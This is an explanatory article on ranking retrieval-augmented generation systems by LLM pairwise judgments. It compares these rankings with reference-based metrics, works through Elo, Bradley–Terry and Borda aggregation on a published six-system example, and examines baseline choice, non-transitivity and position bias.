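# Ranking retrieval-augmented systems by LLM pairwise preference: how stable the rankings are and what they leave undiagnosed

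## Head-to-head judgments, fixed reference targets and what a stable ranking means

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers questions in two steps. The retrieval step searches a collection of documents for relevant passages. In the generation step, a large language model (LLM) reads the question and those passages and writes an answer, often with citations. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Local to Global* that the system has to retrieve a small relevant subset first because the collection holds more text than the model can process at once.

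A retriever may miss the passage that matters, and a language model given the right passage may still overlook it or add material that isn't in it. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore sets separate tasks. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes one task that gives every participant the same ranked passages and tests only the writing, and another in which participants bring their own retriever. A ranking of "RAG systems" may thus compare whole pipelines or only their language models. *MIRAGE-BENCH* (Thakur, Kazi and colleagues, 2024), for example, ranked 19 language models that all worked from the same passages.

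### A question with two answers

In an invented example, a traveller asks a ferry company's help page, "Can I take a folding bicycle on the ferry, and what does it cost?" The retriever finds two passages, and two systems each write an answer from them.

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Passage 1 (ticket rules) | Folding bicycles may travel on the ferry. In a bag they go free; without a bag they cost 6 euros each way. |
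| Passage 2 (timetable notice) | The 8 a.m. crossing does not take bicycles. |
| Short answer | Yes, a folding bicycle goes free in a bag and costs 6 euros each way without one (cites passage 1). |
| Long answer | Yes, you can take a folding bicycle on the ferry, and it goes free if you carry it in a bag (cites passage 1). If you have no bag, the ticket office will lend you one (cites passage 1). The 8 a.m. crossing does not take bicycles (cites passage 2). |

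The long answer's claim that a ticket office lends bags might be true, but neither passage mentions this. The long answer also leaves out the 6-euro charge, while the short answer leaves out the restriction at 8 a.m.

### Pairwise judgments and pointwise scores

A judge is a language model that evaluates answers. In a pairwise judgment, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes this as a function *f*(*i*, *r*ₘ, *r*ₙ) → *s*, where *i* is the instruction, *r*ₘ and *r*ₙ are the two answers, and *s* is either *m* or *n*. Many protocols also allow a tie. In pointwise scoring, the judge receives a single answer and grades it, say from 1 to 10.

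Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, adds two inputs to the definition: the prompt's wording and the judge's settings, which include the choice of model and the order of the answers. An evaluator can therefore change a verdict by changing the prompt or the settings, without changing either answer. Yagubyan also treats the output as a random draw, since the same inputs can yield different verdicts.

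Many pairwise judgments together give a win rate, the share of judged questions on which the judge prefers one system's answer. Studies differ in whether they count a tie as half a win or exclude it from the total. A pairwise judgment requires only a question, two answers and a prompt, so nobody has to know the right answer. But a system's win rate can only be measured against another system, and it depends on which system that is.

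### Fixed reference targets

The alternative is to set a standard in advance and score every system against it. Four kinds of standard matter here, and they require quite different preparation.

A gold answer is a correct answer that an expert writes for each question. Software can count the words that a system's answer shares with it, or a judge can compare the substance of the two. Thakur, Kazi and colleagues had no human-written answers for MIRAGE-Bench, so they used GPT-4's answers as the gold answers.

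Relevance labels score the retriever by grading the passages it returns. In TREC 2025, assessors started with a list of the parts of each question and graded each passage by how many parts it answered. A passage earned 1 if it was merely related, 2 if it answered one part, 3 if it answered two or three, and 4 if it answered four or more. This work is slow. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the manual retrieval results cover 22 of the 105 questions, and that assessors had time for only the three highest-priority submissions from each group.

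A nugget is one atomic fact that a good answer should contain, or a question asking for that fact. A nugget bank is the list of nuggets for one question, and an answer's coverage is the share of those nuggets it contains. Someone has to decide which facts belong in each bank. Dietz points out in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the same bank serves every system, and that anyone who disputes a score can trace it to a particular fact.

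Citation labels record whether a cited passage backs the sentence that cites it. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) used the labels full, partial and no support, and automatically assigned "no support" to sentences without citations. These labels are a fixed target only in a looser sense. The grading rule and the document collection stay the same for all systems, but nobody can label a citation before a system has written it, so each new system needs new labels. Human assessors produced nearly 11,000 labels for 45 submissions on 36 questions, even though the organisers had limited them to the first passage cited in each sentence.

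For the ferry question the four targets come out as follows.

| Target | Needed before scoring | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer ("Yes; free in a bag, otherwise 6 euros each way; not at 8 a.m.") | An expert's answer | Incomplete, nothing added | Incomplete, with an addition |
| Relevance labels | Graded passages | Passage 1 earns 3, passage 2 earns 1 | The same, since both systems had the same passages |
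| Nugget bank (allowed; free in a bag; 6 euros without; not at 8 a.m.) | A list of facts | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Citation labels | A grading rule, the cited passages and the finished answer | 1 of 1 sentences backed | 2 of 3 sentences backed |

When an LLM judge prefers the longer of two answers, it returns only that verdict. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, call such side-by-side comparisons "neither explanatory nor diagnostic", meaning that they give no reason for the preference and no guidance on what to fix.

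### Why evaluators compare answers head to head

Evaluators use pairwise judging by an LLM mainly because gold answers often do not exist. *Evaluating RAG-Fusion with RAGElo* (Rackauckas, Câmara and Zavrel, 2024) compares versions of an assistant that answers staff questions about products at the semiconductor maker Infineon. The researchers had no large set of real questions with expert answers, and asking in-house experts to grade the output would have been slow and costly, so they had an LLM judge the answers in pairs.

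Some questions have many acceptable answers, so no expert could supply a gold answer even with ample time. Edge and colleagues tested their system on such questions, including "What are the main themes in the dataset?", and had an LLM compare two systems' answers on set criteria. *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG* (2026) also has LLMs pick a winner, a loser or a tie on 125 generated questions of the same broad kind, citing the task's lack of gold-standard references.

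Pointwise scoring needs no gold answer either, but its scores tend to bunch together. Thakur, Kazi and colleagues report, as an anecdotal observation, that a pointwise judge they tried for MIRAGE-Bench gave 16 of 18 models the same score, 4 out of 5, which is useless for ranking. This fits the common view, repeated from earlier work in *Who can we trust?* (2026), that pairwise comparisons are more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgment.

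Yagubyan's experiment gives some reason for caution about that view. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored pairs of good answers to 29 tasks and also chose between them, 50 times each way. The pointwise averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, a difference well within noise. When asked to choose, the judges still named winners, and on about a quarter of the tasks more than 20% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority. The study is small, it used older judges, and Yagubyan deliberately picked closely matched answers. Even so, it suggests that part of the spread in a pairwise ranking may come from forcing a choice where the judge has hardly any preference.

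### Two measures of agreement: Kendall's tau and Cohen's kappa

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings of the same systems agree. Take every possible pair of systems and check whether both rankings put the same one on top. With *C* pairs in the same order, *D* pairs in opposite order and no ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

Suppose pairwise judging ranks four systems W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, while nugget coverage ranks them W, Y, Z, X. Four systems make six pairs.

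| Pair | Better by pairwise judging | Better by coverage | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and X | W | W | yes |
| W and Y | W | W | yes |
| W and Z | W | W | yes |
| X and Y | X | Y | no |
| X and Z | X | Z | no |
| Y and Z | Y | Y | yes |

So τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Swapping just two neighbours anywhere in the ranking would have given 0.67. Those neighbours could be the top two, so the winner among four systems can change even when τ is 0.67.

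Published tau values are easier to interpret when converted into the number of pairs ranked in the opposite order. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-evaluate 4,000 head-to-head comparisons between nine chatbots, where each comparison had one human vote. These were general chatbots, not RAG systems, but the procedure is the same. Nine systems make 36 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking, which means it ordered two pairs differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.67, or six pairs, and GPT-6 Luna reached 0.17, or fifteen pairs.

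Cohen's kappa measures how well two judges agree on labels for single items. It is their agreement beyond chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Zero means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters when one verdict is much more common than the others. If two judges each prefer the longer answer on 90% of questions, and choose independently, they will agree on 82% of questions by chance. An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17.

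A low kappa can occur with a high tau because a ranking combines results from hundreds of questions, and mistakes on single questions partly cancel out. In Han and Kim's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.27 with the human votes but a tau of 0.89. The citation labels from TREC 2024 show a similar gap. GPT-4o chose the same label as the human assessor in 56% of cases when the human worked from scratch, yet the tau between the two resulting rankings of submissions was above 0.79.

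### Five senses of "stable"

People who call a ranking stable may mean any of five things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

- The judge gives the same verdict when the two answers swap places in the prompt. In Han and Kim's study this held for between 78.5% of comparisons (GPT-6 Luna) and 89.4% (Claude Opus 5.5).
- The judge gives the same verdict when the evaluator repeats the request. Han and Kim ran about 500 comparisons three times in both orders. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned the same combined result every time, although swapping the answers changed its verdict on about 14% of comparisons in the full set. Yagubyan reports that 13.6% of verdicts flipped on repetition, but the order of the answers varied between runs, so that figure mixes the effect of order with plain randomness.
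- Another judge gives the same verdict, or at least the same ranking. On RAG answers, Chacón Sartori and García (2026), in *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found kappas of 0.54 to 0.75 between Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the two judges named the same overall winner in all six comparisons of systems.
- The ranking stays the same when systems meet other opponents. The 19 models in MIRAGE-Bench make 171 pairs for every question, which tempts evaluators to judge only some of them. Thakur, Kazi and colleagues found that the accuracy of the ranking fell quickly when they did so.
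- The ranking stays the same on another sample of questions. Chacón Sartori and García grouped their questions by topic, and one system's win rate typically strayed about 12 percentage points from its average between groups.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 as the judge to compare many configurations of a RAG pipeline. It reports that the exact order of the configurations depends on the judging protocol, but their separation into broad tiers does not.

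### Stability is not validity

Suppose that, for the ferry question, a judge prefers the long answer in both orders and on every run, and a second judge from another company agrees. The verdict is stable in three of the five senses. But if the ticket office lends no bags, a traveller who trusts that answer will still arrive without one and pay a charge the answer didn't mention.

A ranking is valid if it orders systems by the quality it is meant to measure. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a judge that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence, using harmless rewordings, which should not change the verdict, and small changes of meaning, which should. The judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it for only 31.9% of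 the edits that altered the meaning. The items were single scientific claims, not RAG answers, but going beyond the evidence is very close to what went wrong in the long answer.

Agreement among judges does not show that their verdicts are correct, since judges can share a mistake. Dietz warns that when the judge and the system have similar training data or biases, a high score may mean only that the answer sounds like something an LLM would write. Han and Kim found that where three judges from different providers each chose a winner, all three went against the human vote in 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. This large excess is hard to interpret because each comparison had only one user's vote, and when that user picks the worse answer, three good judges will all disagree with it. Han and Kim say that agreeing more closely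 with these voters does not make a judge's verdicts more correct.

Unstable verdicts can still produce a fairly good ranking. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had small models compare school texts that teachers had already rated for ease of reading. When the two texts swapped places, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their final rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma reversed its verdict on 91% of the pairs closest in difficulty, where a wrong verdict barely changes the ranking, and on 54% of the pairs furthest apart. Brocai and Becker conclude that its verdicts on the far pairs, though inconsistent, were enough to recover the ranking. They accept that this is less reassuring when the competitors are closely matched, as they often are when a team compares variants of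 a single RAG pipeline.

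## Running the comparisons and turning verdicts into a ranking

To produce a ranking, an evaluator has to choose the questions, what the judge reads, whether to allow ties, which pairs to compare and how to combine the verdicts. The RAGElo framework, which Rackauckas and colleagues applied to Infineon's product assistant, is a good example of these choices because they published the judge's prompt and the full table of wins.

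The six competing systems were closely related, and all searched the same 117-page product guide. Three were plain RAG systems, which search once with the user's question. The other three used RAG-Fusion, in which a language model first writes four new versions of the question, the retriever searches with each, and a formula merges the results so that passages near the top of several lists come first. In each group of three, one system searched by keywords (using BM25, a standard formula), one searched by vectors (numerical representations of a text's meaning), and one, the hybrid, combined the two.

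### Questions and answers

Infineon staff in four roles wrote 23 questions, which were too few for a ranking. Rackauckas and colleagues therefore gave four language models extracts of up to ten pages, with the staff questions as examples, and asked for up to ten new questions about each extract. They sampled 200 of the resulting 840 questions, half written by GPT-4 Turbo and half by three Claude 3 models.

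Because every question starts from a passage in Infineon's documents, the set hardly tests how a system behaves when the documents don't contain an answer. Questions written from a passage also tend to reuse its wording, which may have helped keyword search. BM25 clearly beat vector search in this study, though Rackauckas and colleagues suggest a different reason, that general-purpose vectors may fit a specialised field poorly.

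Each system then answered all 200 questions. These 1,200 answers stayed fixed, so the judge could compare the same answer with any number of other systems' answers.

### What the judge reads and what it looks for

A general language model has little information about one company's sensors, so RAGElo works in two passes. In the first, an LLM grades each retrieved passage as not relevant, somewhat relevant or very relevant, and explains the grade in a sentence. In the second, the judge (GPT-4o in this study) receives the question, the two answers, and the relevant passages pooled from the competing systems, along with their explanations. The settings drop any passage that scores below 2, which on a scale of 0 to 2 leaves only the very relevant ones. Pooling gives the judge access to facts that one system's retriever found and the other's missed.

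*RankArena* (Abdallah, Abdalla and colleagues, 2025), a platform for comparing retrieval and RAG systems, shows the judge each system's own document list beside its answer. The prompt instructs the judge to assess the relevance and order of the documents as well as the answer's usefulness, correctness and fit with its source. A system can therefore win because its documents are better, even if its answer is no better than the rival's.

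RAGElo's prompt lists seven criteria: comprehensiveness, correctness, helpfulness, completeness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. It defines a comprehensive answer as one offering several perspectives relevant to the question. Four of the seven criteria favour answers that contain more, and none favours brevity or keeping to the exact product in question. The prompt does instruct the judge to ignore length and order, and not to prefer an answer that contains irrelevant details. Still, Rackauckas and colleagues think the judge probably weighed completeness above precision, and their human expert rated RAG-Fusion higher on completeness and plain RAG higher on precision. Other criteria might have produced a different ranking from the same answers.

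The judge explains its reasoning first and then outputs A, B or C, where C means a tie.

### Ties and pairs

The judge compared all 15 pairs of the six systems on every question, for a total of 3,000 judgments, and declared 761 of them ties, about a quarter. An evaluator who forbids ties gets a winner every time, but Yagubyan's experiment suggested that some of those winners will reflect hardly any preference.

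Judging every pair is called a round robin. For *n* systems and *Q* questions it takes *Q* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgments, or twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

### Elo ratings and the order of games

Arpad Elo's rating system was made for chess. Every player has a rating *R*, and the difference between two ratings gives player A's expected score against player B:

*E*(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A))/400)).

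Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. After each game, A's rating changes to

*R*′(A) = *R*(A) + *K* × (*S*(A) − *E*(A)),

where *S*(A) is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how far a single game can move a rating. Beating a strong opponent earns more than beating a weak one, because the expected score was lower.

The final ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, *K* is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. A is now the favourite, with an expected score of 0.546, so it drops 17.5 points when it loses the second game. A finishes at 998.5 and B at 1001.5. If B wins first, the final ratings swap. The later win counts for slightly more. This makes sense for chess players, whose form changes over the years, but stored answers don't change, and the order in which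 software reads the verdicts carries no information.

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the effect using simulated games. They generated 1,000 results between two models and replayed them in different orders. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of games. When it won close to 50%, a single order could put the wrong model on top, and the average ratings settled only after about 100 reshuffles. In one simulation with three models, A beat B in 51% of games and B beat C in 75%. With *K* at 16, a single order rated B above A by 41 points, while the average over 100 orders put A ahead by 7. With *K* at 1, however, the average over 100 orders still had B 20 points ahead, probably because such small steps had not yet brought the ratings to their correct values.

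This is why Rackauckas and colleagues report the average of 500 tournaments. A tournament is one pass through the stored verdicts in random order, and needs no new calls to the judge. Averaging removes the effect of the order, but all 500 tournaments reuse the same 200 questions, so the average doesn't measure how the systems would do on other questions. Individual tournaments can differ a lot. In an example from *Robust evaluations for RAG with RAGElo*, by Zeta Alpha, the company behind the toolkit, the top two systems score 1262.7 ± 184.1 and 1228.7 ± 208.5 over 1,000 tournaments with *K* at 32. Zeta Alpha says this result cannot separate the top two but is enough to discard the systems at the bottom.

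### Fitting all the games at once

The Bradley–Terry model uses the same kind of curve as Elo but has no sequence. It gives each system *i* one strength *β*ᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*β*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ)).

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Software does this by maximising the sum of *W*ᵢⱼ × ln P(*i* beats *j*) over all ordered pairs, where *W*ᵢⱼ is the number of times *i* beat *j*. A tie can count as half a win for each system. At the maximum, every system's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In effect, the software starts with equal strengths, raises those of systems that won more than the model predicted, lowers those of systems that won less, and repeats until nothing changes. Only differences between strengths matter, so their average can be set to any value. Multiplying the strengths by 400/ln 10,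 or about 174, puts them on the Elo scale.

The Borda count is simpler. On each question, a system earns one point for every rival it beats and half a point for every tie, and its score is the total over all questions. In a full round robin, this score equals the system's average win rate, counting ties as half wins, multiplied by the number of games each system played.

In a full round robin, the Borda count and the Bradley–Terry model always produce the same order. Every system faces all the others, so a stronger system must have more expected wins, and the fitting makes expected wins equal to actual wins. The methods can disagree when schedules are uneven, because Bradley–Terry gives more credit for wins over strong opponents, while a raw win rate rewards a system for having met weak ones. RankArena's leaderboard shares the win rate's weakness. Its "ELO-style" score starts at 1200 and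 adds or subtracts points according to the win rate and the number of votes, without accounting for opponents' strength. Abdallah and colleagues had collected 102 user votes covering 36 models, fewer than six appearances per model on average, so the opponents a model happened to meet could affect its score considerably.

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on human votes about chatbots. In one dataset, 11 models had each played 501 to 529 games. Elo's ranking correlated with plain win rate at 0.91, and Bradley–Terry's at 0.98. In the other, 57 models had played from 954 to 30,416 games, and neither method was better on both measures. Where one model had won most of its games against a second, and the second against a third, Bradley–Terry kept all three in that order 77% of the time and Elo 68%. But Elo predicted the winners of held-out games better,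 with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs up to 1) of 0.90 against 0.82. An evaluator with a full round robin, in which all systems play equal numbers of games, can therefore worry little about the choice of formula, except that Elo's ratings depend on the order of the games.

### The six systems

RAGElo's results show how closely the methods agree on balanced data. In the table below, wins and losses are averages over each system's five opponents, and the remainder are ties. For the two hybrid systems, the published averages differ by half a point from the averages of the individual results, so the table uses averages recalculated from those results. The last column gives scores from a Bradley–Terry fit to the published win table, centred on the same average as the Elo scores.

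| System | Wins | Losses | Borda points (of 1,000) | Published Elo | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Fusion, BM25 | 48.6% | 25.5% | 615.5 | 571 | 571 |
| RAG-Fusion, hybrid | 43.8% | 28.5% | 576.5 | 550 | 547 |
| Plain RAG, hybrid | 36.5% | 36.5% | 500 | 497 | 502 |
| Plain RAG, BM25 | 34.8% | 40.8% | 470 | 487 | 484 |
| RAG-Fusion, vector | 32.8% | 43.5% | 446.5 | 470 | 470 |
| Plain RAG, vector | 27.4% | 49.1% | 391.5 | 436 | 437 |

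All three methods rank RAG-Fusion with BM25 first. But when the judge compared it directly with RAG-Fusion with hybrid retrieval, the hybrid version won 35.0% of the 200 questions and lost 30.5%. The BM25 version still ranks higher because of how both systems did against the other four.

| Opponent | RAG-Fusion, BM25: wins–losses | Margin | RAG-Fusion, hybrid: wins–losses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
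| Plain RAG, BM25 | 49.0–14.5 | +34.5 | 46.0–28.5 | +17.5 |
| Plain RAG, vector | 58.5–27.0 | +31.5 | 49.0–31.0 | +18.0 |
| Plain RAG, hybrid | 53.5–21.0 | +32.5 | 43.5–20.5 | +23.0 |
| RAG-Fusion, vector | 51.5–30.0 | +21.5 | 45.5–32.0 | +13.5 |
| Each other | 30.5–35.0 | −4.5 | 35.0–30.5 | +4.5 |
| Average | | +23.1 | | +15.3 |

The hybrid version beat all five of its opponents but came second. The BM25 version ranked first because it beat the weaker systems by much wider margins, which outweighed its narrow loss to the hybrid. This situation is well known in voting theory, where a candidate who would defeat every other one-on-one, called a Condorcet winner, can lose under the Borda count.

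In this case the direct result is too close to show which version is better. The hybrid version won 70 questions, the BM25 version won 61, and 69 were ties. If the two were equally likely to win each of the 131 decided questions, a gap of nine or more would turn up nearly half the time. The Elo scores imply that the BM25 version should take about 53% of the points against the hybrid version, but it took 47.75%. This is the only one of the 15 pairs in which the Elo order and the direct result disagree. A team choosing between just these two would do better to judge them on more questions than to rely on either the Elo scores or the direct result.

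### One baseline or every opponent

To reduce the number of judgments, many evaluators compare every system with a single fixed baseline instead of running a round robin. If the baseline is one of the *n* systems, this takes *Q* × (*n* − 1) judgments. RAGElo's six systems would have needed 1,000 judgments instead of 3,000.

The ranking then depends on the baseline, as RAGElo's table shows. If ties count as half wins, RAG-Fusion with hybrid retrieval ranks second of five when the baseline is plain RAG with BM25, third when it is plain vector search, and fourth when it is the vector version of RAG-Fusion. The margins behind these changes are small, and some are well within noise, but an evaluator who ran only one of the three comparisons could not tell that the other two would give different results.

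Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied the problem on a larger scale. They used 20 chatbots and the instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against a fixed GPT-4 Turbo baseline. GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair of models twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its stated probabilities. They ranked the models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average.

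Exact position is a harsh test, because when two nearly equal neighbours swap places, both count as having moved. In one such example from the study, GPT-4o won 68% against Llama-3-70B and an older GPT-4 Turbo won 67%, but against Claude 3 Opus they won 68% and 72% respectively. The choice of baseline changed which of the two scored higher, although they split the points evenly when compared directly.

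### When preferences run in a circle

Comparing every system with a single baseline would be safe if preferences were transitive, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and if the margins added up consistently. But a judge's preferences can form a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. This can happen without random error if the judge attends to different qualities in different pairings. Each verdict can then be reasonable, even though no ranking fits all three.

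Xu and colleagues looked for such cases in four groups of three models, chosen so that the gaps between them ranged from wide to narrow. They counted a probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

| Judge | Non-transitive cases, by group of models |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.4% to 4.0% |

With GPT-4 Turbo, the rate was highest where all three models were close in quality, as variants of one RAG pipeline often are. The stronger judges were more consistent, and all three judges are now old, so current ones may well do better.

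These percentages include full circles and also cases such as A tying with B and B tying with C while A beats C, which can easily happen when small differences accumulate. Without the band for ties, GPT-4 Turbo's rate falls to between 0.25% and 2.9%. Order effects account for most of the remaining cases. Among the three closely matched models, GPT-4 Turbo produced 68 non-transitive cases, and in 67 of them at least one of the three verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's own reasoning is a second cause, but only the one case in which no verdict changed supports this.

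They also tested whether changing the prompt helps. Adding a checklist of criteria reduced the number of cases slightly, from 68 to 64, while asking the judge to reason in writing before deciding raised it to 153. Also letting the judge declare ties lowered the number from 153 to 144 under the counting rule with the band for near-even probabilities, but raised it from 47 to 92 under the rule without the band.

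Circles mostly disappear once verdicts are averaged over all instructions. In the full comparison of 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no circles of three models in the overall win rates. When they used a single judgment in random order instead of four, they found one, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Inconsistent margins were more common. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Gaps of this size can change the order of close competitors when the baseline changes.

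Their remedy is a round robin followed by a Bradley–Terry fit, so that no single opponent decides the outcome. They compared the result with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on human votes. Kendall's tau rose from 0.63 for AlpacaEval's ranking to 0.68 for the round robin, and from 0.82 to 0.86 when both rankings corrected for answer length. With that correction, the round robin ordered 13 of the 190 pairs among the twenty models differently from the human ranking, compared with 17 for AlpacaEval. This modest gain takes about ten times as many judgments. With 805 instructions and four calls per comparison, the round robin needs about 612,000 calls to the judge, compared with 61,000 for a single baseline.

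The Bradley–Terry model ranks systems by giving each one a single number, so it cannot represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The fitted strengths of three such systems would be similar, which would hide the pattern. Xu and colleagues accept this limit because circles between whole models were rare in their data. An evaluator can check for circles by publishing the table of direct results next to the ratings, as Rackauckas and colleagues did.

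### When a new system arrives

Xu and colleagues propose a tournament called SWIM (Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking) to reduce the number of comparisons needed to keep a ranking up to date. A new system first plays a random opponent on every question. The software then refits the Bradley–Terry model, picks the opponent whose strength is now closest to the new system's, and repeats, for a total of about log₂ *n* opponents. In their tests, the resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost exactly as well as those from a full round robin.

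RAGElo's current documentation, *Elo-based RAG Agent evaluator*, describes a much cheaper option that selects up to three informative opponents and plays at most ten games, stopping earlier if the rating looks certain enough. For a set of 200 questions judged in one order, adding one system costs the following.

| Method | New judgments with 6 systems already ranked | With 20 already ranked |
|---|---|---|
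| Fixed baseline | 200 | 200 |
| SWIM | 600 | 1,000 |
| Full round robin | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| RAGElo's quick placement | at most 10 | at most 10 |

Ten games are enough to distinguish a very good system from a very bad one. But when two systems are equally good, chance typically moves the score over ten games by about 16 percentage points, or roughly 110 Elo points. Infineon's six systems spanned only 135 Elo points.

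When new systems are added, old pairs need no new verdicts as long as their answers, the prompt and the judge stay the same, and the toolkit reuses stored judgments by default. The ratings do need recalculating, which can change the order of two old systems. If Rackauckas and colleagues had started with only the three RAG-Fusion systems, the hybrid version would have led the BM25 version by 54.5% of the points to 54.25%, with ties counted as half wins. Adding the three plain RAG systems, which the BM25 version beats by more than the hybrid version does, would then have put the BM25 version first.

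A new retriever may also bring in passages that nobody has graded. Grading them takes little work, but if the judge's prompt draws on passages pooled from all competitors, the old verdicts are based on fewer passages than the new ones. Software changes have a similar effect. RAGElo's developers have reworded the relevance grades, and they warn that judgments stored by earlier versions follow the old wording. Changing the judge requires the most rework. Verdicts from two judges should not be combined unless someone has shown that the judges agree, so an evaluator who switches models, or whose provider withdraws the old one, has to rerun every comparison.

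## How the order of the two answers changes the verdict

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because it appears first or second in the prompt. Evaluators usually test for it by submitting each pair twice, once in each order. The inconsistency rate is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes with the order.

Some of these changes are due to random variation in the judge's verdicts rather than position. A judge that chose at random would have no position bias but would still contradict itself on half of all pairs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured this random variation by running judges ten times with the order fixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict every time on 92.5% of prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 76% to 82%.

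An evaluator can measure position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and counting how often it picks the one shown first. A judge without position bias does so half the time. Random changes in the verdicts largely cancel out in this count because they favour the two positions about equally. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured how far 21 judges were from one half on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also had the highest repeatability in the study, so an evaluator who tested only repeatability would have rated it the most reliable.

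### How position bias changes a ranking

Suppose the judge picks the first answer regardless of content with probability *b*, and otherwise prefers system A's answer with probability *q*. Then

P(A wins when first) = *b* + (1 − *b*)*q*

P(A wins when second) = (1 − *b*)*q*.

When the order is random, A's win rate is the average of the two, 0.5 + (1 − *b*)(*q* − 0.5). The table shows the win rates for *b* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.55 and the Elo lead each implies.

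| Order | A's win rate | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 55% | 35 |
| A always first | 68.5% | 135 |
| A always second | 38.5% | −81 |
| Random order | 53.5% | 24 |

A judge with this bias picks the first answer 65% of the time, 15 points above 50%. That is strong but realistic, because it lies between the figures Norman and colleagues report for Gemini 2.5 Flash (12.5 points) and Qwen 3 8B.

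A fixed order can therefore reverse a ranking. If *b* = 0.3 and A's answer is always shown second, A loses whenever *q* is below 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714. A system could therefore lose even if the judge prefers its answers on content 71% of the time.

A round robin can easily show some systems first more often than others by accident. If a program goes down a list and compares each system with those below it, the higher one always appears first. With *b* = 0.3, six equally good systems compared this way would have average win rates of 65%, 59%, 53%, 47%, 41% and 35%, in the order of the list. Infineon's six systems had a narrower spread, from 62% to 39%, counting ties as half wins.

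A fixed order does less harm when every system is compared with the same baseline. If the baseline always comes second, the other systems all benefit from coming first and look better against it than they are. Their ranking stays the same as long as *b* is the same for each.

A random order favours neither system, but it reduces A's lead over an even split from 5 points to 3.5. The number of questions needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so the evaluator needs about twice as many, since (1/0.7)² ≈ 2. For an 80% chance of detecting A's lead at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 1,600 questions instead of about 780.

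### Close answers are the most sensitive to order

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built two sets of comparisons from the same 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of very different ability each wrote one answer to every question. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers. Inconsistency rates were much higher in the hard set.

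| Judge | Six different writers | One writer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Human annotators (50 questions) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The human figures include disagreement between people, because a different annotator judged each order. Comparisons between variants of a single RAG pipeline resemble the hard set, since the same language model usually writes all the answers. Comparisons of different language models on the same passages, as in MIRAGE-Bench, are closer to the easy set.

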